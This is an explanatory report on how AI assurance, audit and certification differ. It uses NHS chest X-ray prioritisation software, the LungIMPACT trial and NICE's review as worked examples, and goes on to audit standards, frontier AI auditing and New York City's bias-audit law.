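# AI assurance, audit and certification: how they differ and how assurance supports decisions

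## The problem assurance addresses, and the basic terms

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating how far an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and communicating the result to the people who rely on it. The practice comes from accountancy, where an independent firm examines a company's financial statements so that investors do not have to take the company's word for them. Other fields, including cyber security, adapted it, and the UK government has encouraged a market for AI assurance since 2021. Many people use "assurance" interchangeably with "audit" and "certification", though both are narrower, and the bodies that write about assurance do not all define it the same way.

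Radiology shows why assurance is needed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,524 AI tools for medicine by 1 July 2026, 1,164 of them for radiology. It adds that vendors' claims often go beyond the published data. A hospital choosing among these tools did not build them and mostly cannot test them.

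### A hospital with a queue of X-rays

Hospitals in England take more than seven million chest X-rays a year, about 2.2 million of them requested by GPs. A chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer has to read each one, and there are too few of both, so an image showing a tumour may wait behind dozens of normal ones.

Suppose a vendor offers one of these hospitals software that examines each X-ray as soon as it is taken and moves the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. The vendor claims that the software is accurate and that patients with cancer will be diagnosed sooner.

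The hospital could try to check both claims itself, but it would see too few lung cancers to do so reliably. Only about 0.6% of the patients whom GPs send for a chest X-ray have lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of this kind of software. The researchers calculated beforehand that they would need about 100,000 X-rays to detect a ten-day change in time to diagnosis, and they needed five NHS trusts (the organisations that run England's public hospitals) to get that many. The Birmingham trust supplied 7,942 X-rays, which at a rate of 0.6% would include fewer than fifty cancers.

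So the hospital depends on what others can tell it. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides this difficulty into two problems. The information problem is how to evaluate, reliably and consistently, whether the system is trustworthy. The communication problem is how to get the evidence from that evaluation to the people who will rely on it, in a form they can use.

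The information problem was severe for chest X-ray software. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what is worth using, looked at 14 products, and its *Committee discussion* records that the committee had no relevant evidence for ten of them. One was qXR, the product in the LungIMPACT trial. Accuracy studies of qXR did exist, but NICE's question was about patients referred by GPs, and only one of the 11 studies its reviewers found across all the products clearly dealt with such patients. People who arrive at an emergency department are more likely to have cancer, and to have it at an advanced stage, when it is easier to see. The committee therefore thought that accuracy figures from other groups were unlikely to apply to patients referred by GPs.

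The communication problem arose when NHS hospitals were choosing AI tools for chest diagnostics. In 2023 NHS England launched a programme that funded 66 trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks, to adopt such tools. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks. Each received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Several complained of too much paperwork, some of it too technical. The bids also took little account of the local setting, and their diagrams of how a tool would connect to the hospital's computers did not match the computers the hospital had described. Some networks coped by asking each panel member to score only the part within their own expertise.

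More documents would not have helped these panels. Solving the information problem does not solve the communication problem, or vice versa. A vendor can give a buyer a large amount of sound evidence without communicating it clearly, or write a clear one-page summary of a weak study.

### Trust, trustworthiness and justified trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. CDEI distinguishes trust from trustworthiness because either can occur without the other.

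*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) asked people at the five LungIMPACT sites, and patients and carers in focus groups, whether they trusted the software. They were broadly willing to have it as a second pair of eyes but unwilling to let it decide alone. Their answers are useful to know before installing the software, but they don't show whether it finds tumours.

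CDEI uses the term "misplaced trust" for trust in a system that does not deserve it, which exposes people to whatever harm the system does. NICE described the possible harms from software used on chest X-rays. Too many false alarms could send healthy people for a CT scan (a more detailed, three-dimensional X-ray), causing anxiety and expense, while missed tumours could delay treatment until the disease is more advanced. A clinician may also look less carefully at an image that the software has marked as normal.

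The opposite error is unjustified mistrust, where people refuse a system that would have served them well. They lose its benefits, but this is harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. In an earlier and much smaller study that Woznitza and colleagues cite, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to a CT scan, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. No AI was involved, but if software could achieve the same, a hospital that rejected it out of general suspicion would be delaying its patients' lung cancer diagnoses by about a month.

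Justified trust means that people trust a system that deserves it. Assurance aims at this, so a good assurance process, unlike marketing, must sometimes lower trust. CDEI allows for this when it says the evidence should let people direct "their trust or distrust accordingly".

Trustworthiness also depends on the use. The same software might deserve trust when it prompts a radiologist but not when it replaces one, so the hospital needs to know exactly what somebody has checked.

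### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Accountants have a settled structure for a single piece of assurance work, which they call an engagement. CDEI borrows their list of its five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The fullest definitions are in *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000* (2020), an edition of an international standard issued by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK accounting regulator.

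The three parties are the responsible party, who is accountable for the thing being examined; the assurer, whom accountants call the practitioner; and the assurance user, who relies on the result. For the X-ray software, these would be the vendor, an outside examiner and the hospital. The roles depend on the question being asked. If the hospital's board wants to know whether its radiology department is running the tool properly, the department is the responsible party and the board is the user. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from a professional body for accountants, still counts this as a three-party relationship, although two of the parties belong to the same organisation.

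The subject matter is the thing assured. It has to be identifiable, and an assurer has to be able to measure it consistently. "Version 4.0 of qXR, reading chest X-rays of adults referred by GPs" meets these requirements much better than "the vendor's AI", which meets neither. The Financial Reporting Council separates the underlying subject matter, here the software's behaviour, from the information that results from measuring it, such as a statement that the software detects a given share of cancers. In many engagements the vendor measures the behaviour, and the assurer examines whether the vendor's statement is materially wrong.

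Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A vendor's promise of "improved workflow" would not meet these requirements. Counting only the cancers found would be relevant but incomplete, because software that marked every image as suspicious would get a perfect score. The hospital could reasonably use the median number of days from X-ray to diagnosis, together with the number of needless CT scans. The user must also be able to see the criteria, because a hospital cannot interpret a "passed" result without knowing what the test was.

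Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. The Birmingham X-rays alone would be appropriate but too few. A hundred thousand images from emergency departments would be sufficient in number, but they would not be appropriate even if more were added.

The conclusion is the assurer's final written statement about the subject matter, measured against the criteria. The NHS panels had to draw their own conclusions from much of the material in front of them, whereas an assurer takes responsibility for drawing one. Under the accounting standard, an assurer who cannot obtain enough evidence for even a qualified conclusion must decline to give one, or withdraw from the work where the law allows.

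### First, second and third party

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, uses a different way of counting parties to describe who does the checking. It is easy to confuse with the accountants' three parties because the wording is nearly the same.

In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. The vendor's in-house accuracy tests are first-party, and so are tests by an outside consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC also counts the product's investors and advertisers as first parties.

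Second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a hospital that tries the software on its own X-rays. ISO/IEC also includes consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer protection law, because it sees them as representing users' interests. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

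CDEI argues that business interests often make first- and second-party checks too weak, on their own, to build justified trust. The argument is strong for the vendor, who gains from a favourable result whether or not it is true. It is weaker for the hospital, which has every reason to want the right answer and mainly lacks the means to get it. A check's independence is also not a measure of its quality. LungIMPACT took place in hospitals that might go on to use the software, although an independent statistician analysed the results. It is still far better evidence than a small test by an outside laboratory with no stake in the result would have been.

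### What a technical standard is

When two assurers examine the same software, the hospital would like them to be asking the same question. A technical standard makes that possible. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes global technical standards as, in essence, agreed ways of doing things, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization develop by consensus. It distinguishes five kinds:

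| Kind of standard | What it settles | What it might settle for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Shared definitions | What counts as a "nodule" or a "missed cancer" |
| Interface and architecture | Formats and connections | How the software passes its results to the hospital's imaging system |
| Measurement and test methods | How to measure a property | Which X-rays to test on, and how to score the answers |
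| Process and management | How an organisation should run its work | How the vendor controls changes to the software |
| Product and performance | Thresholds that a product must reach | The lowest acceptable detection rate |

NICE's committee found that there was no performance standard for the software. Its clinical experts pointed out that a junior doctor has to reach a minimum standard before reporting chest X-rays, and that software had no equivalent benchmark. The committee also could not compare products directly, because none of the studies before it tested more than one.

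The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Taken literally, this is stricter than the position of ICAEW, the accountancy body, which accepts criteria designed for particular users. A hospital and an assurer could therefore agree on their own test and still have a proper assurance engagement, but other hospitals would not be able to compare the result with their own.

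### What "the AI" refers to

People who talk about assuring "the AI" may mean a model, a system in use or a company. The LungIMPACT results show how much these can differ.

Judged as a model, the software looked fairly good at detecting cancer. It marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, about 90%. But it also marked many other things, and its findings differed from the human report on 30% of all the X-rays.

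The trial's main question was about the system in use. On days that the researchers had picked at random, the software alerted staff to suspicious images so that they could read those first. On the remaining days staff kept to their usual order. Readers could see the software's markings on every image throughout, so the only difference was the queue. Across 93,326 X-rays, the prioritising did what it was supposed to do, and the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. Nothing further along moved with it:

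| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | AI prioritising |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Chance could easily produce the two-day difference in time to diagnosis. With only 558 cancers, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are still compatible with a true saving of up to about a sixth. The estimate for CT scans is much more precise and suggests that any benefit is small. Woznitza and colleagues think the likely reason is that hospitals lacked the capacity to act on a faster report. Thirteen hours makes little difference when the typical wait for a chest CT is 15 days.

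An assurer who had examined only the model would have missed this obstacle, because it was in the hospital. Staff similarly told Stavropoulou and colleagues that how useful they found the prioritising depended on the local workload.

Evidence about the company is an even less direct guide to how well its software works. Before bidding in the NHS programme, suppliers had to show that they met medical device and data protection rules and held Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic cyber security. A hospital should want that certificate, but it would be just as valid if the firm's software could not read medical images accurately.

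Even one product in one hospital can have several functions, each needing its own evidence. In June 2026, three months after the trial's results came out, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI from half of England's trusts to all of them by 2029, and called the technology "proven". The department was describing software that helps radiologists read images. LungIMPACT does not contradict it, because readers had that help on both kinds of day. The department's early data show radiologists taking an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight before for the most complex cases. These data measure reporting time, which improved in LungIMPACT without shortening patients' wait for a diagnosis.

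## What "AI assurance" means

Suppose the X-ray vendor tests its software on 10,000 images, finds that it detects 90% of the lung cancers, and sends that figure to the hospital. Accountants would not call this assurance, because no one else has examined the vendor's claim. Systems engineers would count the test result as part of the assurance if it supports a precise enough claim. Under the UK government's definition, the vendor has probably carried out some assurance.

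| | Accountancy | Systems engineering | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, product or state of confidence? | A process that ends in a conclusion, but also the confidence it yields | A product: the grounds for confidence | A process |
| Do a developer's own tests count? | No, though an assurer may examine them | Yes, as evidence for a claim | Yes |
| Does an adverse finding count? | Yes | No, it weakens the grounds | Yes, though official wording varies |

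### Accountancy: a conclusion for somebody else

The Financial Reporting Council's standard is the UK edition of *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants worldwide. *ISAE 3000* defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner aims to gather enough good evidence for a conclusion "designed to enhance the degree of confidence" that users have about a piece of information, such as the vendor's 90%. Those users must be people other than the responsible party.

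Accountants use "assurance" for both the process of an engagement and the degree of confidence it produces. The IAASB uses the second sense when it tells practitioners to obtain either "reasonable assurance" or the weaker "limited assurance".

The vendor cannot give this kind of assurance about its own software, because an engagement needs at least three parties. Its tests still matter, because whoever produces the 90% figure must have a reasonable basis for it, and the practitioner's report cannot replace that basis. Assurance can also come from inside a company. The IAASB describes internal audit as a function that performs "assurance and consulting activities", although a report under ISAE 3000 must come from someone independent.

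If the practitioner finds that the software detects only 70% of cancers, the conclusion is adverse, or qualified if the error is less far-reaching. The hospital will think less of the software, but it will know better how far to trust the vendor's figure. The conclusion covers only the accuracy of that figure, which can mislead readers. If the vendor had reported 70%, the practitioner could have given an unqualified conclusion, unless the criteria included a minimum detection rate. A hospital that saw only the word "unqualified" might then buy the software without realizing that it misses 30% of cancers.

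Accountants exclude two similar services from assurance. One is consulting, where the work is generally for the client's use alone. The other is "agreed-upon procedures", where a laboratory, for example, might run exactly the tests the hospital asked for and report the scores without drawing a conclusion. IAASB treats any work that meets its definition as assurance, whatever the contract calls it.

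### Systems engineering: grounds for believing a claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), a vocabulary for people who build, evaluate or buy complex systems, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance in this sense is a set of good reasons for confidence, not an activity or a feeling. Whether a hospital manager has assurance about a piece of software depends on whether there are good reasons to be confident in it, however sure or nervous the manager feels.

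To engineers, a claim is a true-or-false statement that puts limits on a well-defined property. It can also state how uncertain those limits are, how long the claim applies and under what conditions. For example, a claim might be that version 4.0 of the software will mark at least 85% of lung cancers on chest X-rays of adults referred by GPs, on the hospital's present machines, for the next 12 months, with a stated margin of uncertainty. "The software is accurate" would not qualify, because it neither defines accuracy nor sets limits on it. The vendor's test on 10,000 past images does not establish the 85% claim by itself. Someone also has to argue that next year's patients and machines will be similar enough to those in the test. Engineers set out that argument, with its evidence and assumptions, in an assurance case.

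ISO/IEC/IEEE expects developers to write assurance cases, so their own tests count as evidence. A test that the software fails is a reason to doubt the claim, so it does not count as assurance of that claim. The result could still support a more modest claim, such as that the software detects at least 65% of cancers.

The 2019 vocabulary does not cover assurance for a service that is operated and managed on an ongoing basis, so it fits a fixed version of the X-ray software better than an online service that the vendor keeps changing. The second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), replaced the 2019 vocabulary in December 2025. The new edition adds or changes some definitions but keeps claims, arguments and evidence as the essential concepts.

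The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adapted the engineers' idea to AI. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines AI assurance as the result of gathering and evaluating information about a system. This result can give people "justified confidence" that the system works as claimed and deserves trust in the setting where they use it. Because the system must be trustworthy "in context", the hospital can't rely on accuracy figures from emergency departments for patients whom GPs refer.

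NTIA took the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that had called AI assurance "a lifecycle process". Both say that assurance provides justified confidence, but MITRE uses the word for the work and NTIA for its result. NTIA reserves "audit" for independent evaluations but does not limit "assurance" in this way, which suggests that a developer's own testing can contribute to assurance.

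### The UK government: measuring, evaluating and communicating

The UK government's 2024 guidance defines assurance as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, process, document, product or organisation, which for AI is its trustworthiness. Measuring means gathering data, numerical or otherwise, on how the system works. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for example against an agreed benchmark. Communicating can take the form of a report to colleagues, a dashboard or a public statement, and perhaps eventually a certificate. The vendor in the opening example measured and communicated, but it evaluated only if it also compared the 90% with something, such as the share of cancers that radiologists find unaided.

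A company can carry out AI assurance itself. In one of the government's examples, an online education company wants to use AI to choose videos for its users. Staff raise their concerns in workshops and questionnaires, and the company's internal auditors then rank the risks in an internal report.

In another example, a company hires an outside auditor to check software that screens job applicants. The auditor finds that the software favours people who live in a certain area, so an adverse finding evidently counts as assurance. The auditor then helps the developers fix the problem. Accountants would be uneasy about this, because an auditor who returned the following year would be checking a fix they had helped make. The IAASB lists self-review among the threats to a practitioner's objectivity, and would class help with the fix as consulting.

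Official descriptions of AI assurance do not always allow for an unfavourable result. In the foreword to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a minister calls it "a means of demonstrating the trustworthiness of AI systems". Nobody can demonstrate the trustworthiness of a system that lacks it, so on this wording, finding a system untrustworthy would mean that assurance had failed. The 2024 definition is better because it fits CDEI's aim of helping people to distrust a system when they should.

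### The range of techniques

People also use the word loosely for the whole set of techniques. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes assurance as "a collection of approaches and techniques" for measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or even professionals. CDEI arranges the main techniques along a spectrum, from those for uncertain matters that call for judgement to those for matters that an assurer can settle objectively.

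| Technique | Purpose | A question it might answer about the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | To anticipate wider effects on people or the environment | Will patients whose X-rays drop down the queue come to harm? |
| Risk assessment | To identify what could disrupt or damage the organisation | What would a run of missed cancers do to the hospital's reputation? |
| Bias audit | To look for unfair bias in the data or the results | Does the software miss more cancers in women than in men? |
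| Compliance audit | To check that an organisation follows its policies and the law | Did the vendor handle patients' images lawfully? |
| Conformity assessment, including certification | To show that a product meets specified requirements | Does the software meet the rules for medical devices? |
| Performance testing | To compare results with a numerical benchmark | Does it detect at least 85% of cancers? |
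| Formal verification | To prove mathematically that software satisfies a requirement | Can an X-ray ever vanish from the queue? |

Impact assessment suits future harms that are hard to define. The Canadian government, for example, requires its departments to fill in a questionnaire before they automate a decision. The version that CDEI describes has 48 questions about risks and 33 about ways to reduce them, and the score determines the system's "impact level". Departments all consider the same matters in the same order, but answering the questions still takes judgement, and the score can look more objective than it is.

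Formal verification suits requirements that someone can state exactly. An engineer might prove that no X-ray ever vanishes from the queue, because that has a definite meaning in the program. But no one could prove in the same way that the software finds every tumour, because nobody can specify mathematically what every tumour looks like on an X-ray.

CDEI adds that an AI system's outputs can't be formally guaranteed to be fair, which goes slightly too far. A proof could show that a lending model always gives the same answer to two applicants who differ only in their sex. But it couldn't show that this is the right definition of fairness, so somebody still has to decide that before attempting the proof.

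The techniques complement one another, and the UK government recommends using more of them where the risk is higher. Performance testing alone would not have led the hospital to ask whether patients would be diagnosed any sooner, but a good impact assessment might have.

### "Advice, not assurance"

The UK government's remark that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" is hard to reconcile with this range of techniques, because the government's own list includes impact assessment, which deals largely with risks that no standard settles.

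If an assurer tells the hospital that the software is "acceptably safe" and no benchmark defines the phrase, the hospital has only the assurer's opinion, which it cannot compare with anyone else's or show to be wrong. Accountants have the same worry, and IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". The government also counts agreed ways of running a process as standards. Such a standard could govern how to carry out an impact assessment, even if no standard could determine whether the impacts were acceptable.

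But the remark, taken literally, conflicts with the UK government's own examples. The same guidance lists three things an organisation might want to demonstrate and matches each with a technique and something to measure against. Only the conformity assessment uses an international standard. The compliance audit uses UK data protection law and the impact assessment uses a "proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit", so both would be advice if the remark were strictly true.

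Accountants separate advice from assurance differently. Work counts as advice when it is for the client's benefit and offers no conclusion to anybody else. A consultant who helps a vendor follow an international standard exactly is still giving advice. IAASB, like ICAEW, accepts purpose-made criteria for assurance, as well as criteria from legislation, expert bodies, scholarly journals or commercial products. It does not accept vague expectations or criteria that would mislead users, and the report must warn readers when the criteria serve a special purpose.

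The strongest argument for insisting on published standards is that a vendor could otherwise choose an easy test. IAASB asks practitioners to consider who selected the criteria, and prefers that users had a part in selecting them. This is rather weak protection, because a hospital that cannot evaluate the software may not recognise a lenient test either. A published standard is therefore preferable where a relevant one exists. Work done without one is still assurance, but there is reason to rely on the result less.

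A more defensible claim is that an opinion given without criteria is advice rather than assurance. For an impact assessment, CDEI suggests that an assurer can examine the assessment process and the measures taken to reduce harm. An assurer could therefore conclude that the hospital answered every question, consulted the patients it had promised to consult, and now has someone check the bottom of the queue every day. But an assurer who offers a view on whether the remaining risk to patients at the bottom of the queue is worth taking is giving advice, unless there are criteria for judging that risk.

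Readers may well mistake the first conclusion for the second. The IAASB lets a practitioner examine only those aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria, and says the report "may need to clarify" that it leaves out the rest. This seems too lenient for impact assessments, because the omitted part is often what the reader most wants to know.

### What UK businesses call it

Most businesses choose a different term from the one the UK government prefers. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study by the consultancy DG Cities for the government, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders in human resources, finance and self-driving vehicles. Survey respondents reported which terms they used and preferred for the processes to ensure that AI works and is used as intended.

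| Term | Use it | Prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 28% | 30% |
| AI quality assurance | 26% | 20% |
| AI risk management | 25% | 13% |
| AI assurance | From 10% in financial services to 21% in manufacturing | 10% |

A third of respondents did not know which term they used. Larger organisations favoured "AI governance" more than small and medium-sized ones did (34% compared with 24%). One banker called "AI assurance" "too woolly" and complained that it left out risk.

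These figures are weaker evidence against the term than they look. CDEI uses "AI governance" for all the ways of shaping and controlling AI, and "assurance" for the part that checks whether people follow the rules. Processes that make AI work as intended are closer to governance than to assurance, so the 30% may have chosen the more accurate answer. The survey does not show what those respondents would call a check on whether the processes worked.

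Houghton and King found that 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The most familiar techniques are also ordinary business practices, so people may know the names without knowing how to apply them to AI. Among leaders already using AI, only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that they complied with UK regulations, and half cited a limited understanding of assurance techniques as a reason.

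Half of the respondents thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. About a quarter attributed their difficulties with the terminology to a lack of clear UK definitions, and slightly more to a lack of international standardisation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, later reported that the government was developing a terminology tool. Definitions alone may not be enough, as a developer of self-driving vehicles told Houghton and King that the real question was "what are you assuring?"

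### The sense used from here on

From here on, this report uses "AI assurance" in the UK government's broad sense, to mean the process of finding out how far a system or organisation deserves trust and telling others. The term doesn't cover the results of that process, such as evidence, a conclusion or an assurance case, or the confidence that people gain from them. The process still counts as assurance if its findings are adverse, even if they show that the system or organisation deserves no trust at all. It needs criteria, but these don't have to come from a published standard.

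A developer's own tests also count as assurance once the developer has judged the results against criteria and reported them to someone who will rely on them. This is first-party assurance, and anyone who reports it should say so, because a hospital that reads "assured" may well think an outsider examined the system. The term is broad enough to cover both a vendor's spreadsheet and a year-long independent investigation, so the hospital can infer very little from the word alone about how far to rely on the result.

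## What an audit is

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria or claims, ending in findings. It is one form of assurance, and the term is more specific than "assurance" because an auditor must decide in advance what to compare the evidence with. But people disagree about what an audit covers and whether it is possible to fail one. The disagreement has practical effects in New York City, where employers who use AI to screen job applicants have had to publish a "bias audit" of the software since July 2023.

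### The steps of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) give advice on checking how an organisation runs its work, such as how it controls quality or limits its effect on the environment. They define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the organisation meets the audit's criteria.

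Suppose the vendor of the X-ray software requires its engineers to retest the software on 2,000 stored images, and a manager to sign the results, before any update goes to hospitals. A hospital wants to know whether the vendor follows this rule, so it sends an auditor.

The auditor begins with the scope, which is the places, teams, activities and period that the audit covers. Here it might be the 60 updates that the vendor's chest X-ray team released in 2025. An update from January 2026 would be outside the scope, so the audit would provide no direct evidence about it.

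The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. They can come from laws, contracts, industry standards or, as here, the organisation's own policies. An audit against a company's own policy can't show whether the policy is good. If the 2,000 images came from ordinary GP referrals, only about 12 would belong to patients with lung cancer, so the vendor could follow its rule perfectly and its engineers could still easily fail to notice that an update had made the software worse at detecting the disease.

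Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Test logs and signatures would count, but an engineer's remark that "we always test" would need something to back it up. Auditors rarely have time to look at everything, so they take samples. The previous edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), says that the sampling affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves. If the vendor skipped the test for two of the 60 updates and the auditor picks 20 at random, there is a 44% chance that the sample contains neither and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

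A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. If one of the 20 updates has no test log, the auditor records a "nonconformity", or a "non-compliance" if the criteria are legal. The auditor then reaches a conclusion by considering all the findings in light of the audit's purpose. A missing signature on a completed test might not matter much to the hospital, but an untested update would.

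The audit ends with a report, sometimes followed by a check that the vendor has fixed any problems. Under the 2018 edition, auditors should report significant obstacles and any disagreement with the organisation that they could not resolve. If the vendor withheld the logs for five of the updates, the hospital should be able to read that in the report, not only a favourable conclusion about the other 15.

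### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation examines itself. External audits are either second-party, like the hospital's audit of the vendor, or third-party. ISO's auditing guidelines class regulators as third parties, but ISO/IEC's vocabulary for conformity assessment classes enforcers of consumer protection law as second parties.

ISO defines every audit as independent but allows internal ones, because independence here means that the people who carry out an audit must not be responsible for the thing they audit. This meaning comes from a note to ISO's general definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page reproduces. The vendor's security staff could therefore audit its chest X-ray team. They would be independent of the team but not of the company, whose managers decide their pay and can keep the report to themselves.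 Small organisations may not manage even this much independence, and under the 2018 guidelines they need only make every effort to remove bias. A vendor could truthfully call its software "independently audited" in this sense even if no outsider had ever examined it.

Audits also differ in what they examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction between "process audits", which look at how a company governs and manages its work, and "technology-oriented audits", which look at the properties and capabilities of the AI system. The audit of the vendor's updates is a process audit. In a technology-oriented audit, the auditor might run version 4.0 of the software on new X-rays and compare its detection rate with a stated minimum. A compliance audit can be of either type, because laws regulate both how companies behave and how their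 products perform.

A good result in one kind of audit is weak evidence that another kind would also go well. For example, a careless vendor might have a good product this year and ruin it with the next update.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms that people often use interchangeably. The paper is about the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. Suppose one of these companies publishes the amount of computation it used to train a model, along with a policy that the model must not help with cyberattacks.

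| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring, characterising or analysing the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it | Researchers send the model 1,000 requests for help with hacking and count how often it helps |
| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | An outsider compares the published training figure with the company's computing records |
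| Assessment | Any effort that involves evaluation, verification or both, however informal | A blogger spends an afternoon trying out the public version |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, to provide assurance that information is accurate or that standards are being met | A specialist firm tests the model, checks the training figure, interviews staff and reports whether the company follows its policy |

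Verification, unlike evaluation, needs a claim to start from. The researchers might find that the model helps with 7% of the hacking requests even if nobody had claimed a figure beforehand. If the company had claimed that the figure was below 1%, the same experiment would also count as verification, and would show the claim to be false.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to evaluate the company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, using information that the public cannot see. Verifying claims is not enough because a company can make verification easy by claiming very little. They imagine a company that says only that it thought about safety before releasing its system, which is probably true but useless. ISO expects auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, but if nobody has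 written best practice down, two auditors could easily disagree about what the best AI companies do.

They also warn against "abstraction error", which means judging a whole system or company by one part of it. A hospital would make this mistake if it took the X-ray software's 90% detection rate as a sign that patients would start treatment sooner.

Their general definition of an audit requires only a "qualified party", who could work for the company. But "frontier AI auditing", the practice they advocate, has to be done by people from outside it. A report on such an audit should give its scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, any recommended remedies, and an AI Assurance Level, a grade for how much confidence the findings deserve.

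### Rival meanings of "audit"

Kim and colleagues treat audit as a major element of assurance. To them, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after the system is in use, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process behind the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and helps people improve it. They chose the term "assurance" partly because "audit" suggests punishment. Their distinction is workable, but it conflicts with ISO's definition of an audit, which was written for auditing the kind of process that Kim and colleagues leave out.

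Other researchers use "audit" for most of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. Kim and colleagues mention Raji and co-authors, who describe audits that cover a system's whole lifecycle, and Birhane and co-authors, whose "ecosystem audits" include how a system is designed, developed and deployed.

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that drafts audit rules for AI, wants to reserve the word "audit" for something stricter. ForHumanity's *Taxonomy* says that people in AI ethics call any deep look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency an audit, misusing a term with a settled meaning in finance. An audit in ForHumanity's sense has pass-or-fail criteria, so an auditor cannot report that a company did fairly well on one of them.

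NTIA reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria, which may concern performance, process or both. The auditor may verify a developer's claims, or may judge how trustworthy the system is regardless of any claims.

Suppose the vendor tells the hospital that an outside firm "audited the software in March". If the hospital has ForHumanity's meaning in mind, it will want to know whether the software passed, and may assume that it did. But if the vendor was using the word casually, there may have been no criteria to meet. Confusing the other two meanings can do as much harm. A hospital that expects an audit to cover the whole lifecycle won't ask whether anyone checked how the vendor controls its updates, although the auditor may have looked only at the software's results. If the hospital instead assumes that a lifecycle audit covered only the results, the main harm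 is wasted money, because the hospital pays for a second examination of something that the first one covered.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. Employers in the city who use "automated employment decision tools" in hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, one with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

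The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and selects 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

US employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a convention from federal anti-discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 raises a presumption that the tool may have a discriminatory effect and should be investigated. In the example, the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8, 12 more than it did.

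Local Law 144 does not use the four-fifths rule or set any other passing score. The employer could publish the 0.60, keep using the tool without changing anything, and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

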